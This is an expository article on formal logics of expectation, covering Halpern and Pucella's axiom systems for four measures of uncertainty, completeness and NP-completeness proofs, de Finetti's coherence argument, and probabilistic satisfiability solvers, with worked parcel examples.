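# Logics for reasoning about expected values, under probability and other measures of uncertainty

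## Expected values, gambles and the formal language

A logic of expectation is a formal language whose statements compare expected values, together with rules for deriving one such statement from others. The expected value of a quantity is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a raffle ticket that pays 100 with probability one in a hundred has an expected value of 1. The logic is useful when we know only a few facts about the probabilities, such as "the expected number of parcels is at least one half" and "two parcels are no likelier than none", and want to work out what else must be true.

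Although these logics deal with uncertainty, their conclusions about expected values follow deductively from premises about expected values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) distinguishes logics that keep an ordinary language and are used to study how uncertainty passes from premises to conclusion from logics that put probabilistic operators into the language itself. The logic of expectation belongs to the second group. Its standard version comes from two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, who published the full account in 2007. In *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, they point out that expectation also makes sense for measures of uncertainty other than probability, and they interpret one language over four measures of uncertainty.

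### Worlds, propositions and gambles

Suppose a household is waiting for a delivery, and one parcel, two parcels or none may arrive. Logicians call each complete way things might be a world, so there are three worlds here, w1, w2 and w3 respectively. The set of all three is the sample space, and an event is any set of worlds. Let p be the proposition "at least one parcel arrives", which is true at w1 and w2, and let q be the proposition "two arrive", which is true only at w2.

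| World | Parcels | p | q | Value of p+q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | one | true | false | 1 |
| w2 | two | true | true | 2 |
| w3 | none | false | false | 0 |

The last column treats each proposition as a number, its indicator, which is 1 where the proposition is true and 0 where it is false. Adding the indicators of p and q gives the number of parcels. This sum is a gamble, which is a function that assigns a real number to every world. The word comes from betting. In Wilson's *A Logic of Extended Probability* (1999), a person who accepts the gamble X gains X(ω) units of utility if ω is the true world, and loses if that number is negative. A bet that pays 3 if two parcels arrive and loses 1 if none does is the gamble 3q − ¬p, where ¬p means "not p". It is worth 0 at w1, 3 at w2 and −1 at w3.

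The same gamble can be written in many ways. In the parcel case, p+q has the same value at every world as 2(p∧q) + 1(p∧¬q), where ∧ means "and". The second form is longer, but its propositions are mutually exclusive, so the value at each world can be read off.

If w1 has probability 1/2, and w2 and w3 have probability 1/4 each, then the expected value of p+q is 1/2·1 + 1/4·2 + 1/4·0 = 1. The bet 3q − ¬p has expected value 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The indicator of p has expected value 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is the probability of p. For all four measures of uncertainty, the expected value of an indicator is the likelihood of its proposition. Expected values therefore determine likelihoods, but it is harder to establish whether they carry any further information.

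### Four measures of uncertainty

- A probability measure gives the whole sample space the value 1, gives every event a number between 0 and 1, and gives the union of two events that exclude each other the sum of their numbers.
- A set of probability measures keeps several candidate measures in play at once, so that an event has a lower probability (the greatest lower bound of its values across the set) and an upper probability (the least upper bound).
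- A belief function gives each event the total weight of the evidence that implies it. If a neighbour heard the courier ring, that may support "one or two parcels" without supporting either number in particular.
- A possibility measure gives a union of events the larger of their two values, where a probability measure would add them.

Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, use a bag of 100 marbles to show why one might want more than one probability measure. Thirty marbles are red, and the other seventy are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Red has probability 0.3, but the description doesn't fix a probability for blue. They represent this with a set of measures, one for each α between 0 and 0.7, where blue has probability α and yellow has 0.7 − α. The lower probability of blue is then 0 and its upper probability is 0.7, while for red both are 0.3.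 For a bet that pays 10 on blue, the description determines only that the expected value is between 0 and 7.

Many writers, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in 1931 to Leonard Savage in 1954, have argued that a rational person must use a single probability measure. Halpern and Pucella reply in the 2007 paper that all these arguments rest on assumptions, perhaps the most controversial being that one number can completely characterise the uncertainty of an event. They cite the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities for the case against that assumption, but decline to say which representation of uncertainty is right.

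Wilson notes that a precise probability for a very unlikely event tends to be arbitrary, and that the endpoints of a probability interval tend to be arbitrary too. A cautious, wide interval yields weak conclusions. Wilson instead allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number.

### Two formal languages

The expectation language extends an earlier language for likelihoods from *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, 1988; full journal version 1990). Both languages start from basic propositions, here p and q. Combining these with ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and") gives the propositional formulas, and ∨ ("or") and ⇒ ("if … then") are abbreviations.

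A basic likelihood formula has the form

a₁ℓ(φ₁) + … + aₖℓ(φₖ) ≥ b

where the φs are propositional formulas, ℓ(φ) stands for the likelihood of φ, and the coefficients and b are integers. A likelihood formula is any Boolean combination of these, meaning any formula built from them with "not" and "and". Integers are enough for fractions too, since multiplying out the denominator turns ℓ(p) ≥ 3/4 into 4ℓ(p) ≥ 3. The other comparison signs come from ≥ by changing signs and negating.

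The expectation language replaces ℓ(φ) by e(γ), where γ is a propositional gamble: a sum b₁φ₁ + … + bₙφₙ with integer weights, whose propositions one reads as indicators. An expectation inequality has the form

a₁e(γ₁) + … + aₖe(γₖ) ≥ b

and an expectation formula is a Boolean combination of such inequalities. The language now has two kinds of addition. A plus sign inside e adds gambles, world by world, before anyone takes an expected value. A plus sign outside adds two finished expected values. So 2e(p+q) ≥ 1 and 2e(p) + 2e(q) ≥ 1 are different formulas, and whether they always agree depends on the measure of uncertainty.

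Formulas are true or false in a structure, which consists of a set of worlds, a measure of uncertainty on them, and a truth assignment that specifies which basic propositions hold at each world. An inequality is true in a structure exactly when replacing each e(γ) with the expected value of γ under the structure's measure gives a true arithmetic statement. The formula ¬f is true when f is not, and f∧g is true when both f and g are. If the measure of uncertainty is a set of probability measures, e(γ) is the lower expectation, which is the greatest lower bound of the gamble's expected values across the set. If it is a belief function, e(γ) is the expected belief, and other measures likewise have their own notions of expectation.

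Take the parcel structure with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and three English sentences.

"More likely than not, something arrives" becomes 2e(p) > 1, which is ¬(−2e(p) ≥ −1) without abbreviations. Since e(p) is 3/4, the inequality in brackets is −3/2 ≥ −1, which is false, so its negation is true.

"The expected number of parcels is at least one half" is written 2e(p+q) ≥ 1. The expected value of p+q is 1, so the left side equals 2 and the formula is true.

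The statement "If the expected number of parcels is at least one, then exactly one parcel is at least as likely as two" is written as (e(p+q) ≥ 1) ⇒ (e(p∧¬q) ≥ e(q)). Both parts hold, because 1 ≥ 1 and 1/2 ≥ 1/4.

If the probabilities are instead 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, in the same order of worlds, the expected number of parcels is still 1 and the first two formulas remain true. The third becomes false, because the probability of exactly one parcel is 1/5 and the probability of two is 2/5.

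The bare proposition p is not a formula of the expectation language, because formulas are true or false of a structure as a whole. The operator e applies only to propositional gambles, so the language cannot express "it is likely that the expected number exceeds one". It also has no products of terms, so it cannot directly express independence, which requires the probability of p∧q to equal the probability of p times that of q. Some conditional statements can be expressed indirectly. Wilson rewrites an upper bound on a conditional probability as a linear inequality, and in the same way "given that something arrives, the chance of two is at most a half" becomes ℓ(p) − 2ℓ(p∧q) ≥ 0. The inequality also holds when p has probability zero and the conditional probability is undefined; Wilson treats the constraint as satisfied in that case.

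The syntax also does not record that q implies p. This is obvious to a reader who knows about parcels, but a structure can still contain a world where q is true and p is false. Excluding that possibility requires an added premise, which for a single probability measure can be the formula e(¬q∨p) = 1.

### Validity and proof

A formula is satisfiable if it is true in at least one structure of the kind under discussion, and valid if it is true in every such structure. The third parcel sentence is satisfiable but not valid. A formula f is valid exactly when ¬f is not satisfiable, so a method for deciding one property also decides the other.

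Whether a formula is valid depends on the kind of structure under discussion. The equation e(p+q) = e(p) + e(q) is valid for structures with a single probability measure but fails in some structures with a set of probability measures. The same language therefore gives four logics, one for each measure of uncertainty.

We cannot check validity by inspecting every structure, because there are infinitely many. An axiom system lets us give finite proofs instead. It consists of axioms, which a proof can use at any point, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. The system is sound if it proves only valid formulas, and complete if it proves all of them. Soundness is usually easy to check, but completeness is harder because it requires showing that every valid formula has a proof.

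Halpern and Pucella's four axiom systems each have three layers. The first covers propositional reasoning, with every instance of a propositional tautology as an axiom and modus ponens (from f and f⇒g, infer g) as the only rule of inference. The second takes every valid formula about linear inequalities as an axiom, with terms e(γ) in place of the variables. These two layers are the same in every system, while the third, which concerns expectation, depends on the measure of uncertainty. All four systems still share the expectation axiom that if γ₁ is nowhere greater than γ₂, then e(γ₁) ≤ e(γ₂).

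This is enough to prove that if 2e(p∧q) ≥ 1, then 2e(p) ≥ 1. The gamble p∧q is never greater than p, so e(p∧q) ≤ e(p) is an axiom. It is also an axiom, by arithmetic, that if e(p∧q) ≤ e(p), then 2e(p∧q) ≥ 1 implies 2e(p) ≥ 1. Modus ponens on these two axioms gives the result, which holds under all four measures because no step depends on the choice of measure.

Completeness here covers single formulas or finitely many premises, and it cannot be extended to infinitely many. For example, no structure satisfies every formula in the infinite list e(q) > 0, e(q) ≤ 1, 2e(q) ≤ 1, 3e(q) ≤ 1 and so on, since no positive number lies below every 1/n. But any finite part of the list is satisfiable, since if it stops at n·e(q) ≤ 1, q can have probability 1/n. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so no proof can derive a contradiction from the list. Halpern and Pucella run into this obstacle when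 they prove completeness for sets of measures. It rules out the usual method of modal logic, which builds a structure from a maximal consistent set of formulas.

### Two questions about each measure

Under some measures of uncertainty, the likelihoods of events determine all expected values, so two structures with the same worlds and the same likelihoods give every gamble the same expected value. If the formal language can also express how to calculate expected values from likelihoods, then every expectation formula has an equivalent likelihood formula, and the operator e is only a convenience. Under other measures, two such structures can give a gamble different expected values, so e expresses something that no statement about likelihoods can. Halpern and Pucella found that the likelihood and expectation languages are equally expressive under a probability measure, a belief function and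 a possibility measure, but that the expectation language is strictly more expressive under sets of probability measures.

Another question is how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Ordinary propositional logic is the benchmark. With n basic propositions there are 2ⁿ ways to assign truth values, more than a billion when n is thirty, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. But a satisfying assignment, once given, can be checked quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems with this feature, meaning that every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the length of the problem. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Propositional satisfiability is the standard example, and nobody knows a method that solves it in polynomial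 time on every input.

Satisfiability in the expectation logic is NP-complete for all four measures of uncertainty. It is at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because e(φ) > 0 is satisfiable exactly when φ is. In their paper on upper probabilities, Halpern and Pucella explain that a satisfiable formula of the likelihood logic always has a small model, even though a structure may have infinitely many worlds and a set of measures may have infinitely many members. One therefore need only guess polynomially many numbers, a value for each measure at each state, and check them. The same method works for the expectation logic. Under sets of measures, belief functions and possibility measures, a satisfiable formula of length n is true in some structure with at most n² worlds, and if the structure has a set of measures, n of them are enough. The coefficients must be integers so that the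 numbers to be guessed stay short. Real coefficients cause no difficulty in defining truth, but they complicate the complexity results.

For sets of probability measures, the expectation language is more expressive than the likelihood language, but reasoning in it stays in the same complexity class. For belief functions, every expectation formula can be translated into one about likelihoods, but the only translation that Halpern and Pucella know can make the formula exponentially longer.

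NP-completeness describes the worst case, and some methods take less computation. One, described in *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018), treats every term e(x) as a plain variable, keeps a few chosen inequalities, and uses linear programming to decide in polynomial time whether they are compatible. Its main defect is that dropping the other inequalities loses most of the propositional reasoning. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) reports that when the syntax allows products of likelihoods, satisfiability is complete for a class that contains NP and may well be larger.

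### From Nilsson to the expectation logic

These logics descend most directly from *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson 1986), by Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford. Expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists, had to work with uncertain rules, and many did so by ad hoc techniques with little theory behind them. Nilsson proposed treating a sentence's probability as its truth value, and defined that probability as the sum of the probabilities of the possible worlds where the sentence is true.

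Nilsson's leading example has three sentences: P, "if P then Q", and Q. Of the eight ways to label them true or false only four are consistent, and these give four kinds of world. If someone supplies probabilities for the first two sentences, the probability of Q need not follow exactly, but it must lie within bounds:

P(P⇒Q) + P(P) − 1 ≤ P(Q) ≤ P(P⇒Q)

In the parcel example, someone learns that p has probability 3/4 and "if p then q" has probability 1/2, so the probability of q lies between 1/4 and 1/2. A person who also knows that two parcels cannot arrive unless at least one does can rule out the worlds where q holds without p, and the probability of q is then exactly 1/4. Nilsson expected to get only bounds in most cases. He noted that linear programming could find them in principle, but that realistic problems were usually far too large for it.

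Nilsson had a way of computing with probabilities attached to sentences, but no formal language for stating and proving facts about those probabilities. Fagin and colleagues supplied one, in which Nilsson's lower bound on the probability of q becomes the valid formula ℓ(p) + ℓ(p⇒q) − ℓ(q) ≤ 1, provable from their axioms. They gave complete axioms for two cases. In the first, every event has a probability, and the result is essentially a formal version of the propositional part of Nilsson's logic. In the second, some events may have no probability, and this corresponds precisely to using belief functions in place of probabilities. Satisfiability is NP-complete in both cases.

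Expected values also entered through the logic of gambles that Nic Wilson and Serafín Moral published in 1994. It starts from Walley's theory and describes when accepting some gambles commits a person to accepting another. *A Probabilistic Logic Based on the Acceptability of Gambles* (Gillett, Scherl and Shafer, 2006) later compared it with competing logics. Wilson and Moral's logic can express any linear constraint on probabilities, which Nilsson's cannot. But it treats gambles as functions on a sample space fixed in advance, without a symbolic notation. Adding a new proposition, such as "a parcel is damaged", splits old worlds in two, so the sample space has to be set up again. The 1990 logic avoids this difficulty and is also more expressive, because it has Boolean combinations. It can state, for example, that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.7. Gillett and colleagues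 nonetheless left Boolean combinations out of their own system, whose rules they considered intuitively simpler.

Halpern and Pucella combined the two lines of work. After applying the likelihood language to upper probabilities, they presented the expectation logic in *Reasoning about Expectation*, a 2002 conference paper that left most of the proofs for later. They knew of only one earlier attempt to express properties of expectation in a logic, by Wilson and Moral, which Halpern and Pucella's language covers whenever the initial set of gambles is finite. The 2007 paper added the proofs and corrected a mistake in the rules for comparing gambles. The conference version had assumed that one of any two gambles is always at least as great as the other, as with real numbers. This is false for p and 2q, because p is greater than 2q at w1, where one parcel arrives, and less than 2q at w2, where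 two arrive.

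## Expectation under a single probability measure

Under one probability measure μ, the expected value of a gamble X is the sum of μ(w)·X(w) over all worlds w. If μ gives probabilities to some events but not to single worlds, we can instead multiply each value of X by the probability that X takes it, and add the products. Either way, expectation E has three properties.

- **Additivity:** E(X+Y) = E(X) + E(Y).
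- **Affine homogeneity:** E(aX+b) = aE(X) + b for all real numbers a and b, where the b inside the brackets is the gamble worth b at every world.
- **Monotonicity:** if X is nowhere greater than Y, then E(X) ≤ E(Y).

Some functions from gambles to numbers are not expectations. The function that values a gamble at its best outcome, for example, is not additive. The best outcome of p is 1, and so is the best outcome of ¬p, but their sum is worth exactly 1 at every world, so its best outcome is 1, not 2. By a well-known theorem, if E is additive, affinely homogeneous and monotone, then there is exactly one probability measure μ such that E(X) is the expected value of X under μ for every gamble X.

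### Proof of the representation theorem

Halpern and Pucella give the proof mainly to show what each assumption does, since expectation under other measures of uncertainty has only some of these properties. The proof starts by defining a candidate measure μ, where μ(U) is E applied to the indicator of U for any event U.

The indicators of the whole sample space and the empty event are the constant gambles 1 and 0. By affine homogeneity with a = 0, the expectation of a constant gamble is that constant, so μ assigns these events the values 1 and 0. Every other indicator lies between these two gambles, so by monotonicity every μ(U) is between 0 and 1. If U and V are disjoint, the indicator of their union is the sum of their indicators, so μ(U∪V) = μ(U) + μ(V) by additivity. Therefore μ is a probability measure.

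It remains to show that E is the expectation under μ. Any gamble X with finitely many values is the sum, over its values x, of x times the indicator of the event X = x. By additivity and homogeneity, E(X) is the sum of x·μ(X = x), which is the expected value of X under μ. The measure μ is the only one whose expectation is E, because any such measure must give each event U the value that E gives to the indicator of U.

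In the parcel example, E(p) and E(q) determine the expected value of every gamble on the three worlds. Suppose E(p) = 3/4 and E(q) = 1/4. Then w2, where two parcels arrive, has probability 1/4. The indicator of w1 is p−q, so w1 has probability 1/2, and w3 has the remaining 1/4.

The theorem fails without monotonicity. The function 2X(w1) − X(w2) is additive and affinely homogeneous, but it gives the event "two parcels arrive" the value −1.

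### Expectation before probability

Textbooks usually define probability first and expectation in terms of it. Because of the theorem, one can also define expectation first, as the mathematician Bruno de Finetti did. The statistician Peter Whittle did the same in his textbook *Probability via Expectation*, which starts from axioms for expected values and defines the probability of an event as the expected value of its indicator.

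De Finetti treats an expected value as a price. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, set out his theory as follows. A person ranks gambles by preference, and for each gamble f there is exactly one number P(f) such that the person is indifferent between having f and having P(f) for certain. This number is the fair price of f, at which the person will buy or sell f. The probability of an event is the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.

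De Finetti places one requirement on the prices the person names, which he calls coherence. No finite combination of trades at those prices may make the person lose at least some fixed positive amount at every world.

Suppose a household prices a bet on p at 0.50, a bet on q at 0.25, and a ticket that pays 1 per parcel at 1.00. A trader sells the household the ticket for 1.00 and buys the two bets from it for 0.75. The ticket pays the household exactly what it owes on the two bets, whether that is 0, 1 or 2, so the household always loses 0.25. If it had priced the ticket below 0.75, the trader would have made the opposite trades. The household avoids a sure loss only if it prices the ticket at the sum of the prices of the two bets, as additivity requires.

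Coherent prices have the properties that the representation theorem needs. They are linear, the constant gamble 1 costs 1, and a gamble that pays more than another by at least some fixed positive amount at every world has the higher price. Monotonicity follows. If X is nowhere greater than Y, then for every ε > 0, Y + ε pays at least ε more than X at every world, so P(Y) + ε > P(X). Hence P(Y) ≥ P(X). Pedersen and Alexander also state the converse. If a person has prices for a collection of bounded gambles that contains all constants and is closed under sums and multiples, the prices are coherent exactly when they are an expectation and the person's ranking follows it.

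De Finetti also proved that a person with coherent prices for some gambles can find a coherent price for one more, and he characterised all such prices. This is Nilsson's problem in another form. Given prices for p and "if p then q", the coherent prices for q are those within Nilsson's bounds on the probability of q.

The main reply to de Finetti concerns his assumption of a single price. Halpern and Pucella's objection that such arguments assume one number per event applies here, because the trader's scheme works only if the household buys and sells at the same price. Suppose a less certain household will buy the bet on p for up to 0.40 and sell it for 0.60 or more. Its buying and selling prices are 0.10 and 0.40 for q, and 0.60 and 0.90 for the ticket. The trader can then sell the household the ticket for at most 0.60 but must pay at least 1.00 for the two bets, and so loses money. These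 prices expose the household to no sure loss, even though its buying price for the ticket is higher than its buying prices for p and q combined. Additivity therefore fails for the buying prices, as it often does under a set of probability measures.

Pedersen and Alexander's own theory drops the requirements that a person can compare every pair of gambles, that gambles be bounded, and that each have a real-number price. They prove that any coherent ranking, however incomplete, can be extended to a complete coherent one, and that a complete ranking on a suitable collection of gambles corresponds to an expectation whose values may include infinitesimals. An incomplete ranking is therefore not a sign of incoherence. I think de Finetti's argument is best read as the claim that *if* someone has one fair price for each gamble, those prices should be the expected values of some probability measure.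 It gives little reason to have such prices, and it assumes that payoffs are in units of utility and that trades can be added together. A household that can't afford to lose much money might accept each trade separately but sensibly refuse the package.

### The axioms

Halpern and Pucella's axiom system for this case, AX-prob, follows the representation theorem closely. On top of the two layers that all four systems share, propositional reasoning and the axiom Ineq for linear inequalities, it has five axioms for expectation:

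- **E1.** e(γ₁+γ₂) = e(γ₁) + e(γ₂)
- **E2.** e(aφ) = a·e(φ), where φ is a propositional formula
- **E3.** e(false) = 0
- **E4.** e(true) = 1
- **E5.** e(γ₁) ≤ e(γ₂), whenever γ₁ ≤ γ₂ is a valid inequality between gambles

E1 is additivity and E5 is monotonicity. The other three, together with E1, give affine homogeneity, with *true* as the constant gamble 1. Structures may have infinitely many worlds, but there are no axioms about limits or continuity because no formula of the language can distinguish an infinite sample space from a finite one.

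For real numbers, if x ≤ 2y + z and z = 0, then x ≤ 2y. Ineq therefore gives the same statement with expectation terms in place of x, y and z.

That instance is what we need to prove that the expected number of parcels is at most twice the probability that something arrives. This is clear from the meanings of p and q, but in the logic we have to state as a premise that q implies p, here in the form e(q∧¬p) = 0. We prove e(p+q) ≤ 2e(p) from this premise as follows.

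1. The gamble p+q is nowhere greater than 2p + (q∧¬p). Where p is true, the left side is at most 2 and the right side is 2. Where p is false, both sides equal the indicator of q.
2. By E5, e(p+q) ≤ e(2p + (q∧¬p)).
3. By E1 and E2, the right side equals 2e(p) + e(q∧¬p).
4. By the premise and Ineq, e(p+q) ≤ 2e(p).

Steps 1 to 3 do not use the premise, so they prove something slightly more general. If the probability of q∧¬p is 1/100 instead of zero, for example because the courier's records contain errors, the bound is off by at most 1/100.

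### Inequalities between gambles

E5 applies only when γ₁ ≤ γ₂ is valid, meaning that it holds at every world under every truth assignment. Step 1 above established this by going through the cases. A complete proof system should not have to rely on an outside check, so Halpern and Pucella give a separate logic for inequalities between gambles.

Its formulas are Boolean combinations of inequalities γ ≥ c, where c is a constant gamble. Its structures are sets of worlds with a truth assignment and no measure of uncertainty, and γ ≥ c is true in a structure if γ is worth at least c at *every* world. The axioms are propositional reasoning, an analogue of Ineq for functions, and four axioms about indicators:

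- **G1.** The indicator of (φ∧ψ)∨(φ∧¬ψ) is the sum of the indicators of φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ, and the same holds when both sides have a common coefficient.
- **G2.** a(φ∧ψ) + b(φ∧¬ψ) ≥ 0 holds exactly when a(φ∧ψ) ≥ 0 and b(φ∧¬ψ) ≥ 0 both hold.
- **G3.** *true* is the constant gamble 1.
- **G4.** Logically equivalent formulas have the same indicator.

G2 is the least obvious of these. It holds because φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ are never true at the same world, so neither part of the sum can offset a negative value in the other. G2 helps prove that no indicator is ever negative. The constant 1 is at least 0, so *true* ≥ 0 by G3. *True* equals ψ + ¬ψ by G4 and G1. Taking φ to be *true* in G2 then gives ψ ≥ 0.

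The analogue of Ineq also has a complete set of axioms. They include v − v ≥ 0 and allow one to add a term with coefficient zero, reorder terms, add two inequalities, multiply an inequality by a positive number, and weaken the constant. The corresponding axioms for real numbers include one more, that any number is at least c or at most c. That axiom fails for gambles, so the 2002 version was wrong to rely on it.

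Deciding whether a formula about gamble inequalities is satisfiable is also NP-complete, so replacing the outside check with axioms makes the system self-contained but does not make the checking easy.

The language of gamble inequalities can express q ≤ p, which excludes any world where q is true and p is false. The closest formula in the expectation language is e(q∧¬p) = 0, which allows such a world if its probability is zero. Halpern and Pucella note that the two languages could be merged, but keep them separate for simplicity.

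### Why the axioms are complete

The completeness proof shows that if no probability structure satisfies a formula f, then ¬f is provable. It uses the axioms to turn f into a system of linear inequalities over ordinary variables.

1. Rewrite f as a disjunction of conjunctions, each made up of expectation inequalities and negated ones. If f is unsatisfiable then so is every disjunct, so it is enough to deal with a single conjunction. A negated "≥" becomes a strict inequality.
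2. Use E1 and E2 to break up the gambles, until e applies only to propositional formulas.
3. Replace each propositional formula by atoms. An atom settles every basic proposition as true or false, so N propositions have 2ᴺ atoms. Every formula is equivalent to a disjunction of atoms. Since no two atoms are true together, its indicator is the sum of theirs, and E5 and E1 turn e(φ) into a sum of terms e(δ), with one atom δ in each.
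4. Add the facts that every e(δ) is at least 0 and that they sum to 1. Both are provable from the axioms.
5. Replace each term e(δᵢ) by a variable xᵢ.

The resulting system has a solution exactly when the conjunction is satisfiable. If a structure satisfies the conjunction, the probabilities it assigns to the atoms are a solution. Conversely, a solution gives a structure that satisfies the conjunction, with one world per atom and xᵢ as the probability of the i-th world. So if the conjunction is unsatisfiable, the system has no solution. The negation of the system is then a valid formula about linear inequalities, and so an instance of the axiom Ineq. Undoing the rewriting steps gives a proof of ¬f.

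The formulas 2e(p) = 1, e(q∧¬p) = 0 and e(p+q) > 1 give a small example of the method. They contain two propositions, p and q, so there are four atoms.

| Atom | Variable | p | q∧¬p | p+q | (p+q) − 2p − (q∧¬p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p∧q | x₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| p∧¬q | x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ¬p∧q | x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬p∧¬q | x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading down the columns, the three formulas become

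2x₁ + 2x₂ = 1
x₃ = 0
2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1

where the variables are also non-negative and sum to 1. Subtracting the two equations from the strict inequality leaves −x₂ > 0, which is impossible because x₂ ≥ 0. The set is unsatisfiable, and the subtraction is the core of a proof that it is.

If the last formula is e(p+q) ≥ 1 instead, the subtraction gives −x₂ ≥ 0, so x₂ = 0. The only solution then has x₁ = x₄ = 1/2. It describes a structure in which parcels come in pairs with probability 1/2 and not at all with probability 1/2.

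The coefficients in the subtraction can also be read, in de Finetti's terms, as the stakes of bets. Suppose a household prices the bet on p at 1/2, the bet on q∧¬p at 0, and the ticket p+q at some amount above 1. A trader sells it one ticket and buys from it two bets on p and one on q∧¬p. The household pays more than 1 and receives exactly 1. Its later payoff, shown in the last column of the table, is never more than 0, so it loses at every world. In general, when a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them is a contradiction, and the weights can serve as the stakes of a sure-loss bet. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger 2019) states the general result, which Finger credits to de Finetti, that an assignment of probabilities to propositional formulas is coherent if and only if some probability distribution over the truth assignments satisfies it.

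The completeness proof shows that every valid formula has a proof, but not that the proof is easy to find. The rewriting over atoms doubles in size with each additional proposition.

### Likelihood formulas and small models

Step 2 also shows that the expectation language is no more expressive than the likelihood language in this case. Applying it to every term and writing ℓ for e turns an expectation formula into a likelihood formula that is true in the same probability structures. For instance, 2e(p+q) ≥ 1 becomes 2ℓ(p) + 2ℓ(q) ≥ 1, and e(3q − ¬p) ≥ 0 becomes 3ℓ(q) − ℓ(¬p) ≥ 0. Each propositional formula inside a gamble yields one likelihood term, so the length of the result grows only linearly. Results about the likelihood language therefore carry over. Halpern and Pucella obtain NP-completeness for this case in this way, from the earlier theorem of Fagin and colleagues.

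That theorem depends on the small-model property. Bläser, Dörfler and Liśkiewicz (2024) define this property in *The Existential Theory of the Reals with Summation Operators* to mean that every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most polynomial in the formula's length.

By E1 and E2, each inequality in a conjunction of k expectation inequalities is about the expected value of a single gamble. For example, 2e(p) + e(q) ≥ 1 is equivalent to e(2p+q) ≥ 1. Each world therefore gives a list of k numbers, the values of the k gambles there, and the list of expected values is the average of these lists, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most k+1 of those points. So if the conjunction is satisfiable, it is satisfied by a probability measure on at most k+1 worlds.

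Nilsson's premises show how extra worlds can be removed. Take ℓ(p) = 3/4 and ℓ(p⇒q) = 1/2, without assuming that q implies p. The equations force x₁ = 1/4 and x₂ = 1/2, but they fix only the sum x₃ + x₄ = 1/4 for the remaining atoms. A model that gives 1/8 to each of these has four worlds. Moving probability from x₃ to x₄ keeps every equation true, and when x₃ reaches zero, three worlds remain, which is k+1 for k = 2. In general, whenever more than k+1 worlds have positive probability, some such shift keeps all the expected values fixed, and one can continue it until a world's probability reaches zero.

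The certificate for a "yes" answer is then a list of at most k+1 truth assignments with their probabilities. For a formula with "or" and "not", it also records which inequalities are true. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Finger and De Bona, 2011) shows that these probabilities don't need enormously many digits when the problem is to assign probabilities to propositional formulas. The probabilities are ratios of determinants of small matrices whose entries are nearly all 0 or 1, and a bound that Jacques Hadamard proved in 1893 limits the size of such determinants. If the input probabilities have a fixed number of digits, the precision needed grows only like k·log k.

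Satisfiability is thus in NP, as it is for propositional logic, but adding probabilities can still make it harder for some kinds of formula. Satisfiability for some restricted kinds of propositional formula can be decided in polynomial time. Finger notes that Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the probabilistic version can be NP-complete even for formulas of this kind.

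### How solvers avoid listing the atoms

Although k+1 worlds are enough, a solver still has to find which ones. Most solvers address a restricted version of the problem, probabilistic satisfiability (PSAT), whose input is a list of propositional formulas, each with a probability or a bound on its probability. Written out in full, PSAT is a linear program with one unknown for each truth assignment, so n propositions give 2ⁿ unknowns.

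Finger and De Bona first divide the input into hard rules, which must hold with probability 1, and probabilities for k single propositions. Any instance can take this form at the cost of a few extra propositions. Their solver then uses column generation, a technique from linear programming that keeps a small number of worlds in play and brings in new ones as it needs them. In outline:

1. Start with k+1 worlds that match the stated probabilities, ignoring the hard rules.
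2. Among the ways of spreading probability over the current worlds, find one that puts as little as possible on worlds that break a rule. If that amount is zero, the answer is "yes".
3. Otherwise, the linear program supplies a weight for each of the k probabilities and a constant. A new world can reduce the amount only if the constant plus the weights of the propositions true there is positive.
4. Translate that condition into a propositional formula, add the hard rules, and give the result to an ordinary propositional satisfiability (SAT) solver. If it finds a truth assignment, add that world and return to step 2. If there is none, the answer is "no".

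The program never builds the full list of atoms. It leaves the search through the 2ⁿ possibilities to a SAT solver, a kind of program that researchers have been improving for decades.

In their worked example, at least two of three friends are at a bar every night, but each claims to go on only 60% of nights. The algorithm starts by giving probability 0.6 to the world where all three are there and 0.4 to the world where nobody is, which breaks the at-least-two rule. The SAT solver finds a replacement, in which friends 2 and 3 are there without friend 1. The new world gets probability 0.4, the world with all three friends gets 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 goes to the world with only friend 1, which also breaks the rule. No permitted world improves on this, so the friends' claims are inconsistent.

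In the expectation language, the probabilities are inconsistent because additivity makes the expected number of friends at the table 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, while monotonicity requires it to be at least 2. The solver's failure reflects the same inconsistency, since the final weights in step 3 define a package of bets that has a positive price but never pays more than zero in any permitted world. One such package pays 2 minus the number of friends present and has a price of 0.2. Finger uses the same numbers for three genes instead of three friends, and finds stakes on which the bookmaker loses in all eight possible worlds.

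In the early 1990s, solvers based on column generation handled instances with 140 propositions and 300 formulas. Finger and De Bona's program solved a satisfiable instance with 400 propositions, 400 clauses and 50 probabilities in 0.76 seconds. That instance has more than 10¹²⁰ truth assignments, but a solution needs to give nonzero probability to no more than 51 of them. The program took 29.4 seconds on an unsatisfiable instance with 200 propositions, 800 clauses and 100 probabilities.

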